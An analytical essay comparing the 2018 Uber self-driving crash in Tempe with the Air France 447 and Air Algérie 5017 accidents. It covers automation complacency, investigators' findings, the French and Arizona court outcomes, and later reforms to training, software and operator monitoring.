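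The operator probably would not have streamed a programme beside a colleague whom Uber encouraged to report rule-breaking. It is less certain that the colleague would have prevented the crash, because someone recording events on a laptop also looks down, and Uber had not made that person responsible for braking.

The operator was alone in the car, so any supervision had to come from outside it. Uber had a camera pointed at every operator. Managers told the NTSB that they carried out random checks of the recordings, but Uber could not document how often, and it acknowledged that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Near the end of her last shift, she was looking down about eight times a minute. If her earlier shifts were similar, which nobody has established,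 a few minutes of footage from almost any of them would have been enough to show the problem.

The results of Uber's own checks should have worried it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber classed phone use as a critical offence, punishable by dismissal, but dismissed only nine of them and gave the others remedial training. There may have been more violations, because Uber mostly checked only when it already suspected one. The phone rule was part of a longer policy booklet, and operators did not sign the rule separately.

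Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people, 254 of them operators in Tempe, but it had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also managed safety. Uber required drug tests but carried them out only sporadically. It never tested this operator, even after the crash, when its own policy required a test and her supervisor was at the scene. The NTSB found no sign that she was impaired, but it cited the missing tests as evidence that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

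### How the NTSB explained the distraction

The NTSB assumes that experimental software will fail. A company testing it on public roads must therefore provide several independent protections, so that one can catch what another misses. Uber had reduced these protections by switching off Volvo's braking system, limiting its own system's emergency braking and taking the second person out of the car. Each decision had a technical or practical reason, but each made safety depend more on the remaining operator.

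The NTSB says that people monitor automation less closely when it seldom fails, so they are worse at noticing the rare failure. It cites research on simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation, and its own investigation of a passenger ship that ran aground. It argues that such lapses were predictable and that Uber should have planned for them. It calls the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and concludes that Uber neither recognised the risk properly nor took effective measures against it.

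The day after the board adopted the report, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told the US Senate that drivers do badly at tasks requiring passive vigilance. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt (2019) applied this to Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching. The NTSB had investigated four crashes that happened with Autopilot on, and it found that the driver in the one near Williston, Florida, had disengaged from the task.

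In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, refused to call the crash an accident because, he said, everything about it was predictable except the exact time and place. He listed the operator's glances and attributed her behaviour to "automation complacency" after she had made the same trip successfully 73 times. He said Uber's managers had become complacent too, removing the second operator when testing seemed to be going well. Landsberg also assigned some responsibility to Herzberg for crossing where she did, and criticised federal regulators for issuing only voluntary guidance.

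### Whether "automation complacency" explains anything

Long before the crash, safety researchers had raised an objection that applies to Landsberg's answer. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that labels like complacency rename the behaviour they are supposed to explain. *The danger of losing situation awareness* makes the same criticism of a 2010 model by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, whose work the NTSB uses to define complacency. The paper repeats a warning from the researcher John Flach about circular reasoning, in which an investigator says a person lost awareness because they were complacent, but the only evidence of complacency is that they lost awareness.

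Part of the diagnosis in Tempe isn't circular, because the camera measured how much the operator looked at the road, and its figures would have been the same if Herzberg had never crossed. The general claim that people miss more failures when a machine is more reliable isn't circular either. An experimenter can test it by changing how often a machine fails and counting how many failures people miss.

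The NTSB's explanation of this particular operator's behaviour is again circular. Complacency implies that she stopped watching because the car had performed well, but there is no direct evidence of what she believed about it. The word also implies that her monitoring had declined. Showing this would require comparing her glances in her first weeks with those in March, or her behaviour when the software was driving with her behaviour at the wheel of an ordinary car. The NTSB's report makes neither comparison. Its argument also includes no figure for how often operators in Tempe had to take over, although the research it relies on depends on failures being rare.

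Other explanations fit the recording about as well. Many people use their phones in cars with no automation at all, and Landsberg himself called distracted driving an epidemic. Uber rarely checked its videos, so an operator had little reason to expect to be caught, and the company sometimes let offenders keep their jobs. If her lawyers' account of the Slack messages is right, the distraction was part of her job.

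The timing also fits poorly with any explanation in which the operator's attention faded during the shift. She had put the phone in place before leaving the garage, and her longest glance came only about 15 minutes after the car reached public roads. The NTSB calls that glance deliberate. If complacency was responsible, it had developed over earlier shifts, and by that evening it had led her to plan on doing something other than watching the road.

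Kratter and Morrison used the NTSB's diagnosis in her defence, arguing that if inattention is a typical result of monitoring automation, it cannot be the gross departure from reasonable care that the criminal charge required. This does not follow, because common behaviour can still be seriously careless, and research on why people miss failures while monitoring a machine has little bearing on someone who has arranged to watch a programme. The argument is stronger against Uber, which put people in a role that research suggested many would perform badly. According to the lawyers' letter, the company encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to keep them from becoming complacent. If so, Uber had recognised the problem but responded by giving operators something else to pay attention to.

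The concept therefore explains Uber's failure better than the operator's. A company planning tests needs to know roughly how many of its operators will stop watching, not what any one of them believes about the car. Uber had good reason to expect that some would, both from the research and from its own 18 cases. Why an operator stops watching matters more when choosing a remedy. Removing a duty to read messages would not help with an operator who is watching television, and stricter punishment would not help with one whose attention drifts despite her efforts. An alarm that sounds when the operator looks away for several seconds, like the one Uber installed after the crash, could help in all of these cases because it responds only to where she is looking.

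## How investigators and courts assigned responsibility

### What the official causes leave out

The BEA's list of events for Flight 447 begins with an equipment failure, but the NTSB's statement of cause for Tempe mentions none. The NTSB covers the changing labels, the one-second delay and the disabled Volvo braking system in its separate findings. The statement of cause includes them only indirectly, through Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures".

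The omission follows from the agency's view that experimental software is expected to fail, so investigators need to explain why nothing caught the failure. That is a reasonable way to judge a testing programme, but someone who reads only the statement will not learn that the car tracked a pedestrian without braking for her. The agency also stated as fact that the operator's personal phone distracted her throughout the trip, which her lawyers later disputed.

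The BEA's list starts when the airspeed readings failed, so it leaves out the choice of probes, the earlier incidents and the copilots' training, although the BEA puts some of these in its second list. It also counts things the crew did not do as events, such as failing to connect the lost speeds with the right procedure. None of the 13 crews in the BEA's study visibly applied that procedure either, and they all landed safely. The omission therefore does little to explain why this flight ended differently, although following the procedure would have given the copilots a target pitch.

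The BEA addressed 41 recommendations to aviation regulators and other public authorities. The NTSB made six: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber.

Neither accident report binds a criminal court. But US law bars the use of NTSB reports only in civil suits, so the Uber operator's lawyers could cite the agency's findings in her criminal case.

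### Air France and Airbus: acquittal, then conviction

Under the French penal code, a company can be convicted of involuntary manslaughter if its ordinary negligence indirectly caused a death, whereas an individual who indirectly caused a death must have committed a more serious fault. The causal link must still be certain, and the case against Air France and Airbus depended on whether it was.

Investigating judges dismissed the case on 29 August 2019, according to a chronology by the Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Families and pilots' unions challenged the dismissal, and on 12 May 2021 appeal judges sent Air France and Airbus to trial. After nine weeks of evidence in late 2022, prosecutors concluded that they could not establish blame, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023).

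The court acquitted Airbus and Air France on 17 April 2023, although it found both negligent. Judge Sylvie Daunis listed four failings by Airbus, including not replacing the type of probe involved in earlier incidents and not combining the airlines' reports into a wider picture of the risk. She also noted that the cockpit display gave the pilots less detail than the aircraft automatically sent to engineers on the ground. Press accounts differ on whether she found one failing by Air France or two. Firstpost's *France* reports two, both concerning how the airline circulated a note about the probes to its pilots.

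These errors did not lead to a conviction because the court found "no certain causal link" between them and the crash, as translated in DW's *France* (2023). Daunis said that a probable link was not enough. She still held both companies responsible in civil law, so they owed compensation.

The general prosecutor's office appealed ten days later. The second trial ran from 29 September to 27 November 2025. This time the prosecution asked for convictions, doing so on 26 November according to Bir (2026). On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) puts the fine at a few minutes of either company's revenue.

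The Cour d'appel de Paris, in *Les fautes retenues* (2026), listed four faults by Airbus:

- It had not provided a cockpit message explaining the origin of the fault within the first seconds, although earlier incidents involving all three probes had shown the need for one.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It had kept the fault classified as "major" rather than "hazardous", which left the European regulator unable to order corrective action and prevented the grounding of the aircraft.
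- It had been slow to warn airlines about the risk, which delayed their decisions on training.

The court found Air France at fault for not training its pilots adequately for the situation and for not making proper use of its crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009.

### How the pilots fit the causal chain

Airbus argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the accident and broke the causal chain between its own conduct and the deaths. The appeal court rejected this. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the first court had ignored the causal chain that the pilots' actions were part of. According to Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* (2026), the judges thought the crash could be understood only as a "dynamic process", the result of faults that both companies had accumulated over a long time. On this view, the crew's mistakes resulted from the companies' negligence and could not excuse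 it.

The court did not rule out pilot errors in the last four and a half minutes, but it considered the pilots unprepared for an "extremely complex failure". Madec said they had gone as far as their abilities allowed and "nothing can be held against them". ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

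In its summary, the court describes the contribution of each fault as indirect but certain. The 2023 court had found no certain link, so the two courts disagreed about what the evidence proved. This may be partly because they required certainty about different things. According to the summary, each fault certainly helped to create the situation that made the deaths possible. It is easier to show this than to show that the crash would not have happened without the fault. For example, poor training certainly left the copilots unprepared, but better-trained copilots might still have failed to keep the aircraft level.

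Considering the faults together also makes a conviction easier to justify. Suppose that correcting any one of the six would have had an even chance of preventing the crash, independently of the others. Correcting all six would then have prevented it with a probability of

1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.98

The figure is about 0.94 for Airbus's four faults alone and 0.75 for Air France's two (author's arithmetic, with an invented starting value). The real gain from adding faults together is smaller, because most of the corrections would have worked by preparing the same two copilots and so would have tended to succeed or fail together. Formally, the court didn't need this argument, since it called each contribution certain by itself.

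Some of the faults are hard to accept as causes of the Air France 447 crash. A message identifying the speed fault might have led the crew to the right procedure, but the copilots had already noticed the main thing they would have learned from it, that they had lost reliable airspeed readings. Other crews had kept control without such a message and with little or no training for the fault at high altitude.

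The argument about the missing stall procedure is more convincing, because the pilot flying did roughly what crews were then taught to do at low altitude. The court relied on experts who considered the aircraft still recoverable at 35,000 feet. But the aircraft fell through that height at about the time the captain returned, so the two copilots would have had to apply the procedure themselves. They would have been responding to a stall warning that neither of them mentioned.

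The argument about the fault's classification depends least on the crew. If the regulator had grounded aircraft with these probes before June 2009, the pilots' response to a loss of airspeed readings would not have mattered. This assumes that the regulator would have acted in time. The court's summary presents timely action as something a "hazardous" classification would have allowed, not as a certain result.

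### The companies' appeals

Both companies appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews points of law and does not rehear the evidence. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus objected that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the acquittal. Its lawyer, Simon Ndiaye, said the decision had nothing to do with justice, the law or safety. Air France said it regretted the ruling and pointed out that the courts had twice dismissed its criminal liability, according to Boursorama's *France-Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*. The earlier decisions in the companies' favour show that the link was open to dispute, but not that the appeal judges got the law wrong.

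The Court of Cassation had not announced a decision by early October 2026, so the convictions were not yet final. If it finds a legal error, a court may have to hear the evidence a third time, which the families' lawyer, Alain Jakubowicz, did not rule out.

The victims' families were divided over the ruling. Danièle Lamy, who leads the French families' association and lost her son, said it had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. WTOP reports that Nelson Faria Marinho, who heads a Brazilian association and also lost a son, told the Associated Press he wanted to see the executives of the time in prison. The case was only against the companies, so no individual faced a penalty.

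### Swiftair

Four months later, on 28 September 2026, a Paris court reached a similar conclusion about Air Algérie flight 5017, whose crew had let the aircraft slow down and stall after ice blocked its engine sensors. The court convicted Swiftair, the Spanish company that supplied the aircraft and crew, of involuntary manslaughter and imposed the same maximum fine of €225,000. allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reports that the judges found that negligence in the crew's training had "certainly" contributed to the accident.

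The prosecution argued that the captain had missed a compulsory refresher session on anti-icing, and that both pilots were seasonal staff returning after several months without flying. The court accepted only some of the prosecution's criticisms. It found that the captain had not had a proper proficiency check and that the crew had not flown enough refresher flights after their break, according to HotNews.ro's *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă*.

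These failings are more specific than most of those in the Air France case and concern the pilots on board. But the evidence is thinner in other ways, because the cockpit voice recording was unusable and both pilots had long experience on the aircraft type. Swiftair's lawyers argued that not every crash implies criminal responsibility. According to Boursorama's *Ouagadougou-Alger*, the company maintains that its training met the rules in force and points out that a Spanish court closed the case in 2016. Swiftair had ten days to appeal and did not immediately say whether it would.

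### The Arizona case

Arizona prosecutors decided early not to charge Uber and later charged the car's operator, an Uber employee. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no detailed reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert analyse what the operator could have seen, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately.

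Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Some of the evidence about Uber's software and supervision, which came from the company's own files and staff, may already have been available to them, but they did not have the agency's conclusion that an inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. Uber had also reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, but settling a civil claim does not prevent a criminal charge.

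On 27 August 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. In Arizona, this means causing a death by failing to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, where the failure is a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. She pleaded not guilty, but on 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a different offence, endangerment. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

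Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is normally more serious than negligence, because the person knows the risk and takes it anyway, but the offence does not require that anyone was hurt. The plea therefore settled the case without a court deciding whether the operator's inattention had caused Herzberg's death. The operator's lawyers could no longer argue to a jury that an attentive operator might also have been too late, and prosecutors no longer had to disprove this.

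No court tested the case against Uber either. A French prosecutor could have argued that Uber's decision to leave one person alone in the car, with hardly any checks on her, was an indirect but certain cause of the death. The NTSB's findings would have given that argument considerable support, though the operator's choice to stop watching would have raised the same dispute about whether the causal chain was broken.

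### Elish's "moral crumple zone"

The Arizona case appears to fit a pattern that Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that when a highly automated system fails, people often blame a human operator who had only limited control over it. She compared this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

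Elish's explanation is that control has spread out faster than ideas about responsibility have changed. Designers decide what the automation will do, managers decide how people will work with it, and the operator acts last, within limits the others have set. Courts and journalists still tend to look for an individual whose action led to the harm, and the person nearest the controls is the easiest to find. Elish allowed that blame can fall on the operator by accident as well as by design.

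The outcome in Tempe fits her description. The operator was the only person prosecuted, and the NTSB listed her failure first among the causes. Uber was not charged, although its decisions had made safety depend heavily on her.

The idea of limited control fits the Tempe crash less well. The operator could not see how the software had labelled Herzberg, and its alarm came too late to help. But the brake pedal worked, and she could have got the information she lacked by looking at the road, probably in time to brake.

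Uber's safety driver had broken a clear rule against using a phone while operating the car. If she was watching television, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for that. If she was reading work messages, as her lawyers claimed, Uber would share some of the blame, but that would not explain why she looked away for so long at a time.

Luck also affected the Tempe operator's punishment. Other operators whom Uber caught breaking the phone rule faced retraining or, at worst, dismissal, while she was convicted of a crime because a pedestrian happened to be crossing. Luck affects the punishment of careless drivers in general, and it does not make the blame misplaced.

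Elish argues that the operator is blamed unfairly and that the organisation avoids blame it deserves. In Tempe, the evidence for the second claim is much stronger. Prosecutors could think the operator guilty without concluding that Uber was innocent, because blaming one does not reduce the blame the other deserves.

Flight 447 was one of Elish's main examples, along with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. For several years the French proceedings seemed to support her. Judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in the year her paper appeared, and a court acquitted them in 2023, while the pilots' errors remained the best-known facts about the crash. But the 2026 ruling convicted both companies and declared the pilots free of blame.

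This does not refute her, because the two legal systems gave prosecutors different choices. The pilots in both French cases, Air France 447 and flight 5017, were dead and could not be prosecuted. French law also makes it relatively easy to convict a company of manslaughter, and the families and unions could challenge the judges' decision to close the Air France case. Herzberg's relatives had no comparable way to force a trial of Uber. A better test would be a French case in which the pilot survived and prosecutors had to decide whether to charge the pilot, the companies or both.

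The penalties still fell more heavily on the individual. The Uber operator received a criminal record and three years of probation. Air France and Airbus each received a fine too small to affect their business, but both consider the damage to their reputations serious enough to keep contesting the case.

If Elish's concern is misplaced blame, the French judges may have overcorrected by finding the pilots blameless. They could have convicted both companies and still found the pilots partly at fault, because French law allows a death to have more than one cause. The companies' faults do not fully explain why the pilot flying kept pulling back on the stick in the first seconds, and the appeal court does not try to show in its summary that they do.

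## How the human backup was changed afterwards, and whether the changes work

The Paris appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France for what they had failed to do before June 2009. Both companies and their regulators made some of the missing changes soon after the crash, and Uber rebuilt much of its test programme after Tempe. Some of these changes prevent the original failure, some help the person who has to respond to it, and some add an automatic safeguard in case that person does not respond.

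| Purpose of the change | Airliners | Uber's test cars |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the failure | New pitot probes, tougher icing tests | Software that expects people to cross mid-block |
| Improve the human backup | Training in stalls, hand-flying and surprise | Second operator, shorter shifts, attention alarm |
| Add an automatic safeguard | Speed estimated without pitot probes | Volvo's automatic braking, no delay before emergency braking |

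### New probes and a rule about the autopilot

According to the BEA, Air France began speeding up the replacement of its A330 and A340 probes on 27 April 2009, five weeks before the accident, and finished on 11 June, ten days after it. The new probes were a later model from the same manufacturer, Thales. In August the airline replaced the probes in two of the three positions with ones made by Goodrich, on the orders of EASA, the European aviation safety regulator. It voluntarily changed the third early in 2010.

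EASA's order banned the older Thales model from these aircraft and allowed the newer one in only one position. If ice blocked that probe, the aircraft could still have two airspeed readings that agreed. This should make the fault much rarer, since most of the events on Airbus's list involved the older model. But up to nine involved other probes, so crews still need to be able to handle the fault.

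The tests that probes had to pass were also inadequate. The BEA found that most of the reported events happened outside the icing conditions that the certification rules covered. In 2011 EASA proposed new standards that included ice crystals, and it applied similar requirements to new aircraft types while it worked on the rule.

In December 2010 EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeeds had been consistent for 30 seconds. On TAM flight 8091, the autopilot had re-engaged while two wrong airspeeds agreed, and the wait guards against this. The Jetstar crew had waited only 16 seconds. The order addresses a weakness in the automation by giving pilots one more thing to remember during an already confusing fault.

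EASA's test pilots also simulated multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the fault's classification as "major". But in the 2026 judgment, the court faulted Airbus for keeping that classification. The test pilots knew which fault they were studying, so they were much better prepared than a crew at night over the Atlantic. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the fault is to pilots who do not expect it.

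### Instruments

In many of its recommendations on cockpit displays, the BEA asked regulators only to study a change. It asked EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to evaluate whether airliners should show pilots the angle of attack, arguing that only a direct reading would let a crew recognise a stall quickly. The agencies could comply by considering the idea and rejecting it, and neither went on to require the display on airliners generally.

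The other proposals followed from the faults that had misled the crew of Flight 447. The BEA wanted EASA to consider:

- making pilots switch the flight directors back on themselves after the bars disappear
- removing the bars, or correcting what they show, when the stall warning sounds
- a dedicated message when the computers detect the underlying fault
- a visual stall warning in addition to the spoken one
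- keeping the stall warning available at very low measured speeds

The BEA believed that requiring pilots to switch the flight directors back on would match the way the autopilot works and prompt the crew to check the guidance shown by the bars.

Airbus's backup speed functions use the angle of attack in another way. In steady level flight the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight W, which gives

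V = √(2W / ρSC)

where V is the true airspeed, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient. The lift coefficient depends mainly on the angle of attack, which small vanes on the fuselage measure. A computer that knows the weight, the altitude and the angle can therefore estimate the speed without a pitot probe. The vanes can fail too, but ice that blocks a tube does not necessarily stop a vane.

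Airbus's original Backup Speed Scale shows coloured bands instead of a number, and the pilot keeps the aircraft in the green band. Airbus restricts it to altitudes below about 25,000 feet, so it would not have helped the crew of Flight 447 while recovery was still straightforward. A later digital version calculates a speed that the pilots can read in the usual way. Both versions help a crew who know that their normal speeds are wrong. They would help less when the displayed speeds are correct but the crew do not act on them, as happened for more than half a minute on Flight 447.

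### Training for stalls and surprise

Air France added a simulator session in the summer of 2009. It covered unreliable airspeed in cruise as well as after take-off, flight at high altitude in alternate law, an approach to a stall with the warning sounding, and a landing without airspeed readings. In September Airbus recommended that airlines include hand-flying at high altitude and the unreliable airspeed procedure in their next round of training. The copilots of Flight 447 had received almost none of this training.

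Air France also changed how captains hand over to a relief crew. Since March 2010 the captain has had to name the copilot who will replace him. That copilot takes the left-hand seat and monitors while the other flies. On Flight 447 the copilot who was apparently in charge was also flying, and he had less experience than his colleague. The airline also began introducing a method in which the copilot gives an opinion before the captain decides. With this method, the pilot flying might have got a clearer answer when he kept asking to climb.

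The BEA asked EASA to require regular exercises in hand-flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. It also argued that pilots knew their simulator exercises too well for the exercises to test how they respond to the unexpected. No set of procedures can rule out what the BEA called a "fundamental surprise", and it asked EASA to build surprise into training scenarios.

Regulators largely adopted the recommendations on training. Since 2016, European airlines have had to teach pilots to prevent and recover from upsets (unintended extremes of pitch, bank or speed). New commercial pilots in Europe have also had to take a course that includes at least three hours in a real aeroplane since December 2019. European rules on crew cooperation now cover surprise and startle.

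The FAA's 2013 rule requires airlines to train pilots in simulators for full stalls, upset recovery and hand-flying with unreliable airspeed. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. Congress had ordered better stall training after a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, so the rule would probably exist even without Flight 447.

### Whether the training carries over

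In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how much pilots' practised responses depend on knowing what is coming. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from the standard training programme: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both in the form used in training and in a less predictable one.

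The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when the emergencies were presented in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events were unexpected. The researchers concluded that routine training may produce memorised skills that only partly transfer, because pilots practise the response but don't practise recognising the problem or choosing what to do. This matches the experience of the pilot flying on Flight 447, who had done an unreliable airspeed exercise four months before the accident.

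Landman, Groen, van Paassen and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. They followed the recovery procedure less well when surprised. Because the same pilots did both recoveries, differences in skill between pilots cannot explain the result.

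Both experiments show a weakness in predictable training, but neither shows that another kind works better. Landman and colleagues tested an alternative in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018). One group of pilots practised in a predictable order and the other in varied, unpredictable scenarios. The second group then coped better with an unfamiliar, unexpected problem. The result supports the BEA's advice, but the groups were small, and the test did not come years after the training, as a real emergency might. Pilots in a simulator also know that something may go wrong and that their lives are not at risk.

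Accident statistics cannot settle the question, because fatal loss-of-control accidents involving airliners are so rare that even a large improvement would be hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose two happened in an average year and better training halved the rate. Over five years, we would expect five accidents instead of ten. But if training had made no difference, the chance of five or fewer would still be about 7% (author's arithmetic, using an invented accident rate and treating accidents as independent).

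The rate also depends on more than training. Airlines replaced probes, revised procedures and bought newer aircraft over the same years. Regulators made the training compulsory for nearly all their airlines at once, so there was no comparable group of untrained crews. The category can also include accidents such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

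Airlines could learn more from flights in which the crew recovered. Flight recorders show how far crews strayed from their altitude after losing their airspeed readings, and whether they switched off the flight directors or set the recommended pitch. Repeating the BEA's study of 13 flights, this time with crews trained under the new rules, would show whether more of them now use the procedure. The BEA asked EASA to require analysis of human factors in such events, partly because crews' reports did not always reveal how serious an event had been.

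### Uber's new software

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then it had changed how its software predicted people's movements. According to the NTSB, the new version could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object.

Uber also ended action suppression, the one-second delay before emergency braking, after first shortening it in stages. The software could now brake to reduce the speed of a collision it could not avoid. Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, so the brakes could reach 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. If Uber had changed only the emergency rules before the Tempe crash, and kept the braking limit at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph instead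 of 39 (author's arithmetic).

Uber then simulated the crash with a version of the software from September 2018. The simulated car classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and predicted that she would cross its path. It began braking more than 4 seconds before that moment and avoided the collision.

The car would have started braking almost 80 metres from Herzberg, and it needed only about 42 metres to stop, even within the old braking limits. The result therefore depends almost entirely on recognising her and predicting her path. The changes to emergency braking, which drew much of the attention after the crash, would not have been used.

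The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would respond to a different person. Uber ran it itself, after its engineers had been studying this crash for months, so one would expect the new version to at least pass a test based on it. The simulation also repeated a single set of events, whereas Volvo had varied the pedestrian's speed and angle in its own.

The changes to emergency braking matter more if the driving system makes another wrong prediction. Uber and Volvo moved Uber's radars to another frequency and agreed which system would have priority if both tried to brake, so that Volvo's automatic braking could work alongside the driving system. The NTSB concluded that this made testing safer. A second system that doesn't use the first one's labels and predictions might catch the first one's mistakes.

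Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by late 2019 it was testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. At that speed the car could stop within about 11 metres under the new limits, compared with about 32 metres from 45 mph (author's arithmetic, again assuming a braking limit of 7 metres per second squared). Driving slowly may have reduced the danger more than any of the technical changes. It also meant Uber had not shown that the new braking rules worked at the speed of the Tempe crash.

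### Watching the person who watches

Uber went back to two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat only had to monitor and take over if needed. The other recorded events on the tablet and now also served as a second lookout. Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours a shift to four and required a break after two.

New operators had at least 30 hours of instruction before taking a test car out. Like the pilots' training, this instruction included emergency manoeuvres, but it also covered distraction and how the two people in the car should communicate. The new limits are more realistic, though two hours is still four times Bainbridge's half-hour limit.

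A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The NTSB does not give the exact number of seconds, which matters because the chime has to leave the operator enough time to brake. In the Tempe recording, the operator's last long glance began 6 seconds before impact, and she would have had to start full braking about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop in time.

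| Glance length that sets off the chime | Chime sounds | Time left to react and brake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 4 seconds before impact | 2.9 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 3 seconds before impact | 1.9 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds before impact | 0.9 seconds |

The author calculated these times. Seven of the operator's 23 downward glances in the last three minutes of the trip lasted at least 3 seconds, so a chime with that setting would also have sounded repeatedly before Herzberg appeared, and a supervisor would have received a series of reports. The other 16 glances were too short to set it off. A person who often looks away for two seconds at a time can miss much of the road without triggering the alarm.

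The NTSB has since addressed that gap for ordinary cars with partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page updated in April 2026, lists a recommendation that new cars of this kind warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over time. Driver monitoring should also distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held in front of it. The recommendation would not apply to test cars like Uber's.

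The NTSB concluded that Uber's addition of a second operator and live monitoring only began to correct the poor oversight that had contributed to the crash. No published comparison shows how much longer Uber's operators watched the road afterwards, although the cameras would have provided the data.

Uber also created a safety department and began work on a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across a company. It expected the system to take four to five years, and the NTSB recommended that it finish the work. Uber sold the division to another developer, Aurora, before then. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the agency closed the recommendation on 26 April 2024, but the closure alone does not show that anyone completed the system.

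### The recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona

The NTSB can recommend changes but not order them. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to require a safety report from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads. NHTSA would then check that each company had suitable safeguards, including "adequate monitoring of vehicle operator engagement" (NTSB, 2019). Companies could already submit such reports voluntarily, and Uber did in November 2018.

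In a reply dated 6 March, NHTSA (2020) declined both recommendations, arguing that developers did not agree on how to evaluate this information and that voluntary reports were the quickest way to achieve openness and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to class its response as acceptable. In April 2026 the NTSB still listed both recommendations as open and the response as unacceptable.

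NHTSA had a point, because a regulator without agreed standards may end up just approving paperwork. But the NTSB was also asking for safeguards that anyone could check without first agreeing on how to evaluate the software. For example, Uber could have told a regulator in 2018 how often it reviewed its operators' videos, and the answer would have revealed a serious problem.

Before the crash, an Arizona executive order of 1 March 2018 required companies testing empty cars to confirm in writing that the vehicle could reach a safe state if its driving system failed. The state had no process for checking these statements. Companies testing with a person inside did not have to submit one, so Uber did not. Under the order, a human backup was enough of a safeguard, and companies did not have to show how they trained or supervised that person.

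The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every developer to submit an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that the state have experts review each application before granting a permit. More than six years later, the NTSB still lists both recommendations as awaiting a response. In December 2020 it closed a similar recommendation made to the association of state motor vehicle officials, but it notes that many states still lack such requirements.

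### Test drivers under California's new rules

California regulates testing much more closely. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the new rules, approved on 28 April 2026, as the most comprehensive in the country. A company must test with a driver in the vehicle, and then without one, before it can offer a commercial service. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial use and a heavy one needs a million.

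Driving the required miles can reveal common faults but not rare ones. A system that covered 100,000 miles without a serious failure could still have one about every 33,000 miles, by the calculation used for the Tempe operator's 73 circuits (author's arithmetic). The death rate on American roads is only slightly more than one per 100 million miles. Testing with a driver first therefore leaves many of the rarest failures to appear in later stages, when no one is in the driver's seat.

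California also changed what companies report about their test drivers. They used to report every time the automated mode was switched off, including as a precaution. Under the new rules, they report only when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that leaving out routine events gives a clearer picture of the real risks.

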